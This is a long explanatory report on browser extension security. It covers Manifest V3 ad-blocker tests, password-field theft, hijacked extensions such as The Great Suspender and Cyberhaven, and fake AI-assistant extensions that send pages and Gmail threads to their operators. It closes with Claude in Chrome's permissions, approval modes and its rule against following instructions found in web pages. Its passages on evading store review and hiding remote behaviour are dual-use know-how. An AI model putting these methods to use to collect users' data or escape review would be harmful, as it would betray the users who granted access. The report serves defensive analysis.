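*Privacy vs. Profit* compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites that showed ads. The experiment began in November 2024. The researchers ran ten copies of Chrome side by side. One had no ad blocker, eight each had one version of one blocker, and the last had all four V3 versions. Each copy visited the same pages, accepted cookies and scrolled down while other extensions counted the ads and recorded network requests. The researchers repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

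The two groups showed no statistically significant difference. On average, they differed by 0.04 blocked ads and 1.62 blocked trackers per site. Stands was the only blocker whose two versions differed significantly, and its new version was better, blocking about 26 trackers per site instead of 20. Running all four blockers together didn't make them less effective, so the shared limit on rules caused no visible problem. Two further samples of almost 200 sites each gave similar results.

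The researchers also compared 100 pairs of screenshots. They found no noticeable flickering, but in 14 pairs the Manifest V3 blocker left an empty placeholder where the older version didn't. The reverse happened in only two pairs.

These results show that the worst predictions about ad blocking were wrong, at least for ordinary ads on ordinary sites. The experiment used home pages, default settings and a European internet address, and it didn't focus on video ads. It also left out sites that tried to prevent ad blocking. Manifest V3 might make the most difference on these sites, because developers may need to change their rules quickly to keep up with them. The experiment also didn't cover the security extensions that worried Traverso and Guarnieri.

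### Password fields

Nayak and colleagues, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether an extension could still steal passwords under Manifest V3. They built one disguised as a ChatGPT tool. Its code could find any element on a web page and read its contents, but contained no mention of passwords. After installation, the extension fetched from a server the short piece of text that identifies a password field, then used it to find the field and read whatever the user had typed there.

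The server sent only data, so the extension didn't break the technical ban on remote code. Chrome Web Store reviewers had all of the extension's code, as Google intended, but not the instruction that made the code dangerous, and the extension passed review.

The researchers then examined the login pages of the 10,000 most popular websites and found that none actively protected the password field from scripts. About 1,000, including Google and Cloudflare, also put the password in the page's source as plain text. An extension with access to the page could read the field either way.

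Of more than 160,000 extensions in the store, about 28,000 (about 17 percent) had the permissions needed to read sensitive fields, and 190 stored the contents of password fields in variables in their code. An earlier version of the study, *Exposing and Addressing Security Vulnerabilities in Browser Text Input Fields* (Nayak, Khandelwal and Fawaz, 2023), reported that 12.5 percent had the necessary permissions, so the exact share evidently depends on the sample and method.

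Password managers have to read password fields, so an extension that does this isn't necessarily malicious. Kassem Fawaz, one of the researchers, said in an article published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2023 that password theft by this method was not "something that actually is happening", but that nothing prevented it. The team later used a large language model to examine the suspicious extensions' code and found one that sent passwords over the network.

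Extensions can take more than passwords from a signed-in page. In *Arcanum*, Xie, Kasi Murali and colleagues (2024) tested all the working extensions in the Chrome Web Store on seven sites, including Gmail, Facebook and PayPal. They found hundreds that automatically extracted users' content from the pages, affecting millions of people. Some may have needed the content for a service the user wanted, but the result confirms that extensions were still collecting it on a large scale.

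Nayak and colleagues suggested two ways to protect passwords from extensions. Websites could use a new kind of input field that keeps its contents in a private variable, or the browser could alert the user when an extension reads a sensitive field. Liu and colleagues had proposed hiding password fields from most extensions in 2012, but browsers didn't adopt the idea, possibly because it would have interfered with password managers. An alert would let password managers keep working, though people who use one might see the alert so often that they stop reading it.

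## Trusted extensions that turned hostile after an update

Taking over an extension that people already use is often easier for an attacker than publishing a new one, because a new extension has to get past Google's reviewers and then attract users. Chrome installs an update silently unless it triggers a new warning, so whoever controls the next update usually gets all the access that users have already given the extension.

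The developer of The Great Suspender sold it to a stranger. An attacker tricked a Cyberhaven employee into granting access to publish the company's extension. A group that Koi Security calls ShadyPanda ran its own extensions normally for years before making them malicious.

### The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, saved memory by suspending inactive tabs. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, announced that he was handing over the project's GitHub repository and the right to publish the extension in the Chrome Web Store. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, recalls that the announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't name the new maintainer. Anyone could read and copy the code, but only the owner of the store account could send updates to users, and Oemcke was free to sell that account.

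The new owner did nothing visible until October 2020, when version 7.1.8 appeared in the store without any change to the public code on GitHub. Most active users received the update automatically, according to *The Great Suspender*, an account by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's TAG Security group.

Calum McConnell, one of the users, looked for a list of changes, couldn't find one, and came across people on GitHub who suspected that the new version was malicious. He collected the evidence in a public warning, *URGENT* (calumapplepie, 2020). Version 7.1.8 downloaded a script from owebanalytics.com and ran it. The address seemed to belong to Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring website visits, and for a few days the investigators thought there might be an innocent explanation. On 6 November one of them discovered that the site had nothing to do with the tool and that its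 script was very different from the tool's. Anyone who opened the script's address directly received a harmless version.

The update also requested permission to intercept and change all the user's web requests, supposedly for a new screenshot feature. Chrome would not have asked users to approve this if they had already accepted the warning about all websites. It probably didn't ask, because McConnell says he learned of the release only from a notice built into the extension, which few other extensions have.

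Nobody established exactly what the script took. One investigator concluded that it intercepted every request and generated extra requests for advertisements, which would have let the owner track users and defraud advertisers. People who examined saved copies found no code for stealing passwords. But the server could have sent different scripts to different people, and McConnell still feared in February 2021 that the owner had collected passwords and login cookies. The extension's setting for turning off tracking also stopped the script, but calumapplepie pointed out that most users didn't know the setting existed.

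At least one user reported the extension to Google on 29 October 2020. Microsoft flagged it as malware in Edge in November, and the owner responded with version 7.1.9, which no longer loaded the script but kept the new permissions, so a later update could have restored the script without any prompt. Most people with version 7.1.8 never received 7.1.9, apparently because 7.1.8 had switched off automatic updates. Google removed the extension from its store and disabled it in users' browsers on 4 February 2021, about four months after the malicious update and a month after news outlets had reported the problem.

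McConnell thinks the warning spread slowly because users who discovered the problem were angry for a while, perhaps reported it to Google, then uninstalled the extension and left the discussion. Newer posts pushed the warning further down the page, and the remaining users had no reason to look for it.

### Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking their company's data. Its Chrome extension can detect, for example, when someone copies files from an important database into an insecure tool (SiliconANGLE, *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users*, 2024).

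The attack on the extension's users began on 24 December 2024, when an attacker sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address. A developer clicked on the email and arrived at a genuine Google page, which asked whether he wanted to give an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to his Google account. He misunderstood the request and agreed. His account had two-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google didn't ask for a second factor, and the attacker never needed his password (Cyberhaven, 2024).

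The attacker could now publish in Cyberhaven's name. They copied the clean extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed the Chrome Web Store's usual security review, and Chrome began installing it.

The extension's background code downloaded a configuration file that named a site to target, and a new content script collected data from that site. On the computers Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. When a signed-in user opened Facebook, the extension took their access token, cookies, user ID, and details of their personal, business and advertising accounts. It also watched for clicks and checked the page for QR codes, which Cyberhaven believes the attacker wanted to use to get past two-factor authentication. Because the configuration file contained only settings, this method didn't depend on the remotely hosted code that Manifest V3 bans.

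Cyberhaven's reports don't list its extension's permissions, but the malicious version must have had access to Facebook's pages and cookies to take the data it did. A tool that watches for data leaks to any website has an obvious reason to request broad access. The reports also don't mention a new consent prompt. Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*, says only that the attack affected browsers that updated automatically while the malicious version was available.

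According to Cyberhaven's chief executive, Howard Ting, the malicious code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December, a little over 25 hours. The company's security team detected it after about 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. Cyberhaven notified affected customers later that morning and released a clean version.

The number of people the attack reached is less clear. LayerX (2024) presumed that it affected all of the extension's users, more than 400,000, but Cyberhaven says that only a portion of its customers received the malicious version. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that some computers had downloaded a configuration file aimed at ChatGPT, which left the malicious code unable to send any data. It puts these computers at .0002 percent of those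 affected. That would be less than one computer out of 400,000, so the figure is probably a mistake.

The campaign that compromised Cyberhaven's extension may also have compromised more than 30 others, with over 2.6 million users between them, according to an investigation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton cited in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) concludes that the campaign had run for months.

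### ShadyPanda

An extension can also turn malicious without changing hands. In December 2025, Koi Security reported on five extensions, including one called Clean Master, that had behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024. An update then made them download new JavaScript every hour and run it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. The extensions logged the sites people visited, sent browsing histories to the attackers and collected enough technical detail to recognise each browser again. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the code behaved harmlessly if someone opened the browser's developer tools to examine it.

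These five extensions had 300,000 users. Koi researcher Tuval Admoni, quoted in Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*, describes the group as "striking through silent updates", so the update must have relied largely on permissions that users had already granted. Admoni adds that Google had featured and verified some of the group's extensions, which made people more likely to trust them.

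Koi believes the group spent those years deliberately building trust. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the publisher planned the attack in 2018 or thought of it later. Either way, users had no protection, because the permissions they had granted to a useful tool also covered what it did after the update.

A second group of five extensions affected far more people, with more than four million installations. The publisher of Clean Master in Edge had added them to Microsoft's store in 2023. On 1 December 2025 they were still recording every address visited, every search and every mouse click, and sending the data to servers in China. Microsoft removed them after Koi published its report. Google had acted faster, according to TechRadar's *4.3 million have installed this malicious browser extension on Chrome and Edge*.

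*DarkSpectre*, Koi's follow-up report, raised the total from 4.3 million to 5.6 million users. Koi had searched for other extensions that used the same web addresses and found more than 100. Nine were actively malicious, but over 85 were what Koi calls "sleepers", extensions that so far did only what they advertised. The additional 1.3 million "victims" therefore seem to include many people whose extensions hadn't harmed them. Koi expects the sleepers to turn malicious because earlier extensions did. That suspicion is reasonable, but Koi sells a product for detecting such extensions, so it has an interest in making the threat sound large.

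### Consent to one version, inherited by another

The table compares the three incidents. For ShadyPanda it covers only the Clean Master group, because the date of the malicious update is known.

| | The Great Suspender | Cyberhaven | ShadyPanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher whom users had accepted | Dean Oemcke | Cyberhaven | The group itself, then behaving normally |
| Who released the malicious update | An unidentified buyer | An attacker using Cyberhaven's account | The same group |
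| Users | About 2 million | Part of more than 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Time before anyone stopped it | About four months | About 25 hours | Up to a year and a half |
| Who discovered it | Users | The publisher | A security company |

Users of all three extensions had agreed to give access to the version they installed. Chrome tied that access to the extension's store entry, so it carried over to any later version, whoever had written it. Carefully checking The Great Suspender's code and developer in 2019 therefore gave a user no protection in October 2020.

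Chrome could ask users for consent again whenever an extension changed owners. This would have warned users of The Great Suspender, although many might have accepted the prompt without reading it. It would not have helped Cyberhaven's users, because the attacker published through the company's own account, or users of ShadyPanda's extensions, because the owner stayed the same. Asking for consent to every update would cover all three cases, but people with a dozen extensions would see the prompt often and have no way to judge the new code.

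The differences in detection time make sense given who published each extension. Cyberhaven was an honest publisher with a security team and a strong incentive to notice that someone had replaced its extension. In the other two cases the publisher was the attacker, so discovery depended on outsiders. McConnell says he would never have looked into the update if he hadn't been bored.

### What store review catches

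Google reviews extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, a 2015 paper by Jagpal and colleagues at Google, has the best figures on how well this works. Their system, WebEval, examined an extension's code, ran it in a test browser and considered what was known about its developer. Over three years Google identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10 percent of those submitted to the store. The researchers put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5 percent, and Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation.

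Those results are impressive, but fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users, an average of over half a million each. A review system can catch nearly all malicious extensions and still leave many people exposed, because the few that get through can become popular. The detection rate is also more than ten years old and excludes malicious extensions that Google never discovered. Checking a developer's record gives reviewers a reason to be wary of new accounts, but it can mislead them when someone buys or breaks into an established one.

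In *What Is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass used historical records of the store to study extensions that contained malware, broke Google's policies or had known vulnerabilities. These extensions had reached almost 350 million users in under three years. Malicious extensions stayed in the store for a little over a year on average, and vulnerable ones for more than three years. Half of the extensions known to be vulnerable were still available, and still vulnerable, two years after researchers disclosed the flaws.

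Google's median of 25 minutes and Hsu and colleagues' average of a year in the store measure different things. Google's median included thousands of extensions that it removed before many people could install them. Hsu and colleagues' average may include the time before an extension turned malicious, which in ShadyPanda's case was about six years. Their user total counts installations, so someone with three bad extensions counts three times. They also relied largely on Google's removals to identify malware and policy violations, so they missed whatever Google had missed.

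*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), another study of the store's review process, notes that many users trust extensions because they are in Google's catalogue. The paper describes how effectively the process detects extensions that break the rules as "unexplored", so nine years after the WebEval paper, outsiders still knew little about how well it worked.

Attackers have learned to hide malicious behavior from reviewers. One extension in Koi's follow-up report, "New Tab - Customized Dashboard", waited three days after installation before contacting the attackers' server, so a reviewer who tested it for an afternoon would have seen an ordinary new-tab page. It then activated on only about one page load in ten. The server sent it JavaScript disguised as an image, and the operators could change that code at any time.

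Koi blames this on stores that check extensions "once at upload". But Google reviews updates too. It reviewed the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension and approved it, even though the reviewers had a clean earlier version to compare it with. A new file that collects data from whatever site a server specifies might look suspicious in a recipe saver, but Cyberhaven's product was meant to monitor what employees do on websites.

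### Campaigns in 2026

In 2026, extensions were still turning malicious after apparent sales. The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer* (2026) describes two such extensions by one developer. One of them, QuickLens, let people search with Google Lens and had 7,000 users. Its developer offered it for sale on an extension marketplace two days after publishing it. The owner listed in the Chrome Web Store changed on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February.

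The update left QuickLens's original features working but removed security headers, which sites send to browsers to restrict what can run on their pages. Every five minutes, the extension requested new JavaScript from a server, which it ran in each page by attaching it to an invisible image. John Tuckner of Annex Security said that "the actual malicious code never appears in the extension's source files". Pantelaios and Kapravelos had used a similar trick in their tests of Manifest V3.

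The second extension, ShotBird, took screenshots and had 800 users. Google had given it a "Featured" label in January 2025, about a year before it changed hands. The new version showed users a fake Chrome update. Users who followed its instructions installed malware on their computers, which gave the attacker access beyond the browser. The malware could capture what they typed into forms and take passwords saved in Chrome.

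Larger campaigns followed. The security company Socket found 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge that stole login details and emptied people's cryptocurrency wallets. It published the findings on 27 August 2026 in Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026). TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) puts the number of people at risk at 80,000. Victims can change a stolen password, but they usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so even a quick removal would come too late for some of them.

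*Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives the largest recent count. The extensions had 13.4 million installations and earned their operators money by sending people's searches through servers the operators controlled. This is less serious than emptying someone's wallet, but searches can reveal a great deal about a person's health, work and finances.

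Some attackers can change what an extension does without updating it. Zargarov, in *Cuando las extensiones de productividad se convierten en plataformas de ataque*, describes 32 Chrome and Edge extensions that posed as word counters, note-taking apps and YouTube tools. They had only about 6,150 users. Most of them downloaded configuration files that specified which sites to act on, so the operators could change what the extensions did without store review. Zargarov recommends that stores also inspect the outside sources of an extension's settings. That would help with files that reviewers can see, but a server can send reviewers a harmless file and everyone else a different one, as The Great Suspender's server did with its script.

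### Removal and allowlists

Google can remove an extension it considers malware from the store and also disable it in users' browsers. Disabling The Great Suspender protected people who had never heard that it was malicious, but Google gave them little help with the consequences. Many lost the tabs they had suspended, and one user in the GitHub discussion described spending days recovering 450 of them. At least two users said Chrome didn't disable their copies until May 2021, three months after the rest.

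Removing an extension from a store doesn't always remove it from browsers. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* reports on 17 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Edge, some available since 2020, with more than 840,000 downloads. The browser makers removed them from their stores, but users still had to uninstall them. Admoni warned that ShadyPanda's code also remained on infected browsers after the stores removed the extensions.

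Removing a malicious extension also can't recover what an attacker has already taken, including session cookies that still work. For this reason, after Cyberhaven replaced the malicious version of its extension, it still told affected customers to change their passwords and check their logs for suspicious activity.

Companies can go further by using an allowlist, which lets employees install only approved extensions. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2024) recommended strict allowlists a few days after the Cyberhaven attack. A company with a short allowlist would probably have kept out most of the extensions in the 2026 campaigns, since few employers need a new-tab page or a third-party screenshot tool. It would also have fewer extensions to check when researchers published the names of malicious ones.

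An allowlist by itself would not have protected Cyberhaven's customers, because they had chosen its extension to protect their data and would have put it on the list. Approving an extension by name also approves its future updates, unless the company controls which version its employees receive.

Cyberhaven decided it needed more control over updates. It wrote in its final analysis that the Chrome Web Store offers publishers few security controls and doesn't let Cyberhaven sign its own extension. The company planned to host the extension on its own servers, have its other software check the extension for tampering, and let customers decide when to install new versions. It also restricted who could publish to the store and arranged for its security team to hear about every new release.

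A company that waited two days before installing each update would have avoided the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, which was available for only about 25 hours. But it would also have received urgent security fixes two days late. The delay would not have protected anyone from The Great Suspender, because Google took four months to remove it.

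## AI assistant extensions that copied pages and conversations

Reviewers and cautious users can be suspicious of a new-tab page that reads the user's mail, because it doesn't need to, but an AI assistant has a good reason to read pages. Someone who clicks "Summarise" on a long article wants the extension to read it, and most of these extensions have to send the text to a server because they don't run a language model in the browser. They answer questions and draft text but, unlike browser agents, don't click through sites for the user.

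### The AiFrame campaign

In February 2026, LayerX's *AiFrame* described 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users. They had names such as "AI Assistant", "Gemini AI Sidebar" and "ChatGPT Translate", and several carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" badge. LayerX found that they shared the same code, permissions and servers, although they looked like separate products. LayerX's own list has 32 entries, however, and TechRadar's *Fake Chrome AI extensions targeted over 300,000 users to steal emails* gives a higher number of downloads. Five extensions account for about 86 percent of the installations on LayerX's list.

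LayerX analyzed "AI Assistant", an extension with 50,000 users. The extension covered the current web page with an iframe, a frame that displays a page from another site, which loaded claude.tapnetic.pro. The user saw what looked like the extension's own interface. When the remote page requested the contents of the current tab, the extension's content script extracted the title and text and sent them back. This worked on any page the user was viewing, including pages behind a login. The remote page could also send a message that started speech recognition and returned a transcript, although the browser's microphone permission might have prevented that.

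Manifest V3's ban on remote code didn't prevent this, because the code ran inside the frame, as it would on any website. Reviewers could read the packaged code, which carried out commands from the frame, but the operator could change the page in the frame at any time without submitting an update to the store.

Suppose Recipe Saver worked this way, and its packaged code sent the text of the current tab whenever the frame requested it. During review, the frame might request the text only after the user pressed "Save". A month later, it could do so as soon as it opened, without any change to the package. LayerX says the operator could also add new capabilities silently. That is true of what the frame displayed, such as a fake login form, but the frame could use only the browser functions that the packaged code exposed to it. Reviewers could therefore have determined the full range of requests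 the server could make, but not which ones it would make.

Fifteen of the extensions, including some that didn't advertise help with email, also had a content script just for Gmail. The script repeatedly read the text of the open conversation, sometimes including drafts. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent the text to the operator's servers.

LayerX shows what the extensions could collect and where they sent it, but not what the operator did with it. The way the operator disguised the extensions is better evidence of bad intent. It used dozens of names, many borrowed from well-known AI products, and a website with no working product or identifiable owner. Gemini AI Sidebar, which had 80,000 users, disappeared from the store on 6 February 2025. Two weeks later an identical copy appeared under a new name and went on to gain 50,000 users.

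The campaign also continued after LayerX's report. In April 2026, DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) linked seven extensions to the same operator, including an original AiFrame extension renamed from "Google Gemini" to "AI Agent". All seven were still in the store, with a combined 134,000 installations, according to SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* (2026).

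One of the seven, AI Chat to PDF, exported people's Gemini conversations as promised. It also tagged each message in a way that would make it easy to extract, and tried to charge users for access to Gemini, which is free. Another extension generated two-factor login codes and had access to every site, but its code never used that access. DomainTools thinks the operator was saving the permission for a malicious update, which wouldn't need new consent. This is plausible, since generating a login code doesn't require reading web pages.

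### Fake assistants that gave real answers

Seetharam and colleagues narrowed 5,551 AI-themed extensions to a set of candidates by checking the publishers' records and the extensions' reviews, source code, and network traffic while running. They then examined the candidates by hand and found 154 malicious extensions. Adding 187 that others had already reported brought the total to 341.

According to the paper, only 29 of these posed as generative AI tools, although its table lists 30. Of those 30, 18 are marked as previously reported, which leaves 12 fake AI tools among the 154 new discoveries. Many of the others made money in cruder ways. One belonged to a group of 75 that included a Pokémon-themed mouse cursor and steered users towards unwanted software. The 154 therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI assistants spy on their users.

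Some of the fake assistants worked well. "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", which had about 350 installations, forwarded questions to the real DeepSeek service and displayed its answers. It also contacted a second server, which 11 of the security scanners on the website VirusTotal flagged as malicious. The first two versions were clean. The version that added the second server also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, which made the addition harder for a reviewer to find.

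The "Perplexity Search" extension changed a browser setting so that questions typed into the address bar went to its operator's server. The server then redirected the browser to the real Perplexity, so the user got the expected answer. The official Perplexity extension uses the same setting to send questions directly to Perplexity.

Supersonic AI, which had only 26 users, is harder to judge. It offered to summarise emails and write replies in Gmail and Outlook. When someone clicked "Generate reply", it sent the whole email thread to its own server. It also sent each email the user opened, without waiting for a click, in order to summarise it. In the researchers' test, one of these emails contained a verification code for a LinkedIn account.

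Seetharam and colleagues call this data theft, but a genuine assistant that prepared summaries in advance might send the same text in the same way. They considered the server untrustworthy, though only one of 97 VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and they don't report what the operator did with the mail. The code and traffic they describe aren't enough to tell whether Supersonic AI was designed to steal data or was a carelessly built product.

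### What popular assistants send

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) measures what popular AI assistant extensions send to their servers. The preprint covers ten assistants with 30,000 to 4 million installations each, and the final version, published in August 2025, covers nine.

The researchers routed Chrome's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. They visited 20 websites with each assistant, signing in to ten of them with their own accounts. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then asked a follow-up question, for 200 tests in all.

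Nine of the ten assistants sent the user's questions to the developer's own server, which then typically queried a language model from a company such as OpenAI. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent them directly to the user's ChatGPT account. Harpa collected the full contents of the page on all 20 sites. On the sites where the user was signed in, assistants collected medical records, a student's grades and entire email threads. Merlin was the only one that also captured what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax refund page.

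Vekaria and colleagues say that collecting the medical and student records broke US privacy laws, but they don't examine whether those laws cover an extension that the patient or student chose to install.

Five assistants also sent data to outside analytics services, which developers use to study how people use their products:

| Assistant | Installations | Data sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
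| Sider | 4 million | Chat and user identifiers | Google |
| Merlin | 1 million | The user's question, chat and user identifiers | Google |
| MaxAI | 800,000 | Address of the page | Mixpanel |
| Harpa | 400,000 | Address of the page | Mixpanel |
| TinaMind | 50,000 | Chat and user identifiers | Google |

None of the ten assistants appeared to record ordinary scrolling, clicking or navigation, although some responded automatically to Google searches. The researchers had asked for a summary of every page, so a user in their position would have wanted the assistant to read at least some of it. But few people who ask about a tax form expect the developer to receive their social security number, and an analytics company doesn't need to know which page they were reading.

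Developers can also keep data after answering a user's question. To test this, the researchers played a rich man from Southern California who loved horses. They revealed these traits, then opened a new tab and asked questions such as "Am I rich?" According to their summary of the final results, Monica and Sider built profiles from all five tested traits and used them to personalise answers, even in a new tab. In the preprint, however, both assistants also answered "yes" to some of these questions when the researchers had revealed nothing, so some of the apparent memory may have been guesswork.

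### Telling wanted from unwanted transmission

Seetharam and colleagues list version 2.13.0 of TinaMind as malicious, citing an investigation of the Cyberhaven attack, while Vekaria and colleagues audited version 2.14.2 as an ordinary popular assistant. Both versions could offer the user the same service with the same access to pages.

A host permission lets an assistant read a page, but it doesn't restrict why the assistant sends the text to a server. The developer might delete the text after summarizing it, keep it to build a profile of the user, or sell it. All three can begin with the same request to the same server. Whether the user would have agreed depends on what they asked for, how much of the page the answer required and what happened to the text afterwards.

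### Limiting where the data can go

A browser could let an extension read pages but contact only the servers its developer had declared, much as Liu and colleagues proposed in 2012. If the fake DeepSeek extension had declared only DeepSeek's server, the browser would have blocked its connection to the second server. The same rule could have stopped Merlin from sending questions to Google Analytics, unless its developer had declared that address too.

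Limiting extensions to servers they declare would have done little about AiFrame. The operator's server provided the assistant's interface, so the extension would have declared that server, and users would have had to judge its address. One of the operator's addresses was gemini.google.tapnetic.pro, which a user could easily mistake for Google's. The rule also wouldn't have protected the social security number, which went to Merlin's own server. Once data reaches a permitted server, the browser can't stop the developer from passing it on.

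Granting access only when the user clicks would limit when an extension can read a page. With `activeTab`, Supersonic AI could not have read every email the user opened, and AiFrame's frame could have read a page only after the user invoked the extension there. But the extension could still send too much of that page. Wiseone, another of the ten assistants, asks for consent on each new website, and this approach has the same weakness.

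### Keeping private pages off the server

Perplexity's extension is unusual because it sends only the page's address when the user asks for a summary. Perplexity's server then fetches the page without being signed in as the user, so it gets the version any stranger would see rather than the signed-in page. Vekaria calls Perplexity "the most private assistant we found in our study" in UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025). However, the assistant can't explain the user's own medical record or summarise their mail, and Perplexity still learns the page's address.

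A model that runs on the user's computer could read private pages without sending them anywhere. UC Davis suggests that browsers provide such models for extensions to use, and Google was already testing one in Chrome in 2025. If a summariser using such a model didn't need the internet, the browser could block everything it tried to send, without working out which transmissions the user wanted. The block would have to cover images and frames that the extension added to web pages, since Bang! used those to covertly send out passwords.

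AiFrame's operator would not have accepted this restriction voluntarily, so it would protect users only if they or the store favoured extensions that did. It also can't help people who specifically want ChatGPT or Claude, whose names AiFrame used, because those assistants run on their makers' servers.

UC Davis also suggests that developers use lists of words such as "cancer" or "health" to recognise sensitive pages and avoid collecting them. Such a filter might reduce accidental collection by honest developers, but it would also block users who want help understanding a diagnosis, and a malicious developer could leave it out.

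### Telling users what an extension collects

The Chrome Web Store shows what data developers say they collect, but these disclosures were a poor guide to what the ten assistants collected. Only Sider, Harpa and Wiseone listed website content. Merlin listed personal information and location, but not the contents of the pages and forms it captured. Harpa also stated on its store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", which the recorded traffic contradicted.

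More accurate labels would help people choose between honest products by showing, for example, that one assistant sends page addresses to Mixpanel and another doesn't. They would also give regulators a specific promise to enforce. UC Davis suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission set guidelines for developers and enforce existing privacy laws more strictly. That could work against a company with a known owner and a product to protect, but AiFrame's operator hid their identity and replaced an extension within two weeks of losing it.

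## Claude in Chrome: an agent installed as an extension

Claude in Chrome is an extension from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The user opens a panel beside the current page and types a task for Claude to carry out. Its store listing, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome (Beta)*, showed 900,000 users in January 2026, and AI Central's *Open Sesame!* later reported more than seven million downloads.

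Chrome applies the same permission system to Claude in Chrome as to an ad blocker. Anthropic has added its own system, which controls which sites Claude may use for a task and what it may do on them.

### What Chrome lets the extension do

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 permissions that users grant when they install the extension. Some are minor, such as detecting the screen size. Others give Claude a lot of power. It uses `tabs` to open and switch between tabs, `scripting` to read the text of pages, and `downloads` to save and open files. With `alarms`, it can start tasks on a schedule without the user clicking anything. `nativeMessaging` connects the extension to Anthropic's programs on the user's computer.

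The most powerful permission is `debugger`, which Claude uses to click, type and take screenshots. It triggers the all-sites warning by itself. Anthropic's list doesn't mention host permissions, but the manifest probably requests some, because `scripting` only works on pages an extension can access. Even without them, `debugger` can reach pages on every site.

The list doesn't include `cookies` either, but Claude, like a content script, can use a session without reading its cookie. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that Claude opens new tabs for its tasks and shares the browser's login state. If a user is signed in to 40 sites, the extension can reach all 40 from the day they install it.

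Anthropic could have made its extension request access to each site as an optional host permission, but content scripts are worse at operating websites, partly because a site can ignore script-generated clicks, and Chrome doesn't let developers make `debugger` optional. OpenAI also chose broad access for its ChatGPT extension. According to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), that extension can read and change data on all websites once installed, but asks the user before entering each new one.

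### Approval modes

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which the user chooses from a menu in the chat box. In "Manually approve", Claude waits for the user's consent before acting. In "Automatically approve", it keeps working while a safety check reviews each action. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking for approval at every step. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't ask, and nothing checks its actions.

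The extension has two side panels, a classic one and a newer one. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose sessions users can continue on other devices, and it defaults to "Automatically approve". TechRadar's *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser* reported the upgrade on 13 August 2026. By the end of that month, users on the Max and Team plans had the Cowork panel, Pro users were due to get it within weeks, and Enterprise customers got it once an administrator turned it on. Users can switch back to the classic panel. Anthropic's guide gives no default for the classic panel, or for tasks that users start from the desktop app or from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

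Manual approval also differs between the panels. In the classic panel, Claude writes a plan that names the sites it will use and describes what it will do. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works independently within the plan but has to ask before using any other site. In the Cowork panel, Claude asks before each action instead of writing a plan, and the user can allow that action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.

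The plan is like a manifest for a single task. It names two or three sites rather than every site, and the user reads it when they know what they want done. This is closer to least privilege than Chrome's install warning, but unfortunately the newer panel no longer includes it.

On some websites Claude requests approval for every action. The user can end these requests by choosing "Always allow actions on this site", a permission that lasts until they revoke it in the extension's settings. Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization, such as the one a Cyberhaven developer mistakenly granted for access to a Google account.

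Anthropic prohibits other actions even when the user approves them. Claude may not buy anything, make payments or trades, create accounts, permanently delete messages, or follow instructions it finds in emails or web pages. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that Claude can't open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and that it asks before opening financial sites.

These rules are not fully consistent. Anthropic says some actions need explicit permission in every mode, but it also describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude doesn't stop to ask. The permissions guide allows Claude to enter sensitive information with approval, while the safety guide lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may never do. A user who read both guides still couldn't be sure whether Claude would enter their tax number in a form.

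### Copying an invoice

Suppose someone asks Claude to copy an invoice from their email into their accounting site. They are signed in to both and use the classic panel with manual approval.

| Step | What Chrome does | What Anthropic's controls do |
|---|---|---|
| The user enters the task | Shows no prompt, because the user accepted the permissions at installation | Claude proposes a plan naming both sites, and the user approves it |
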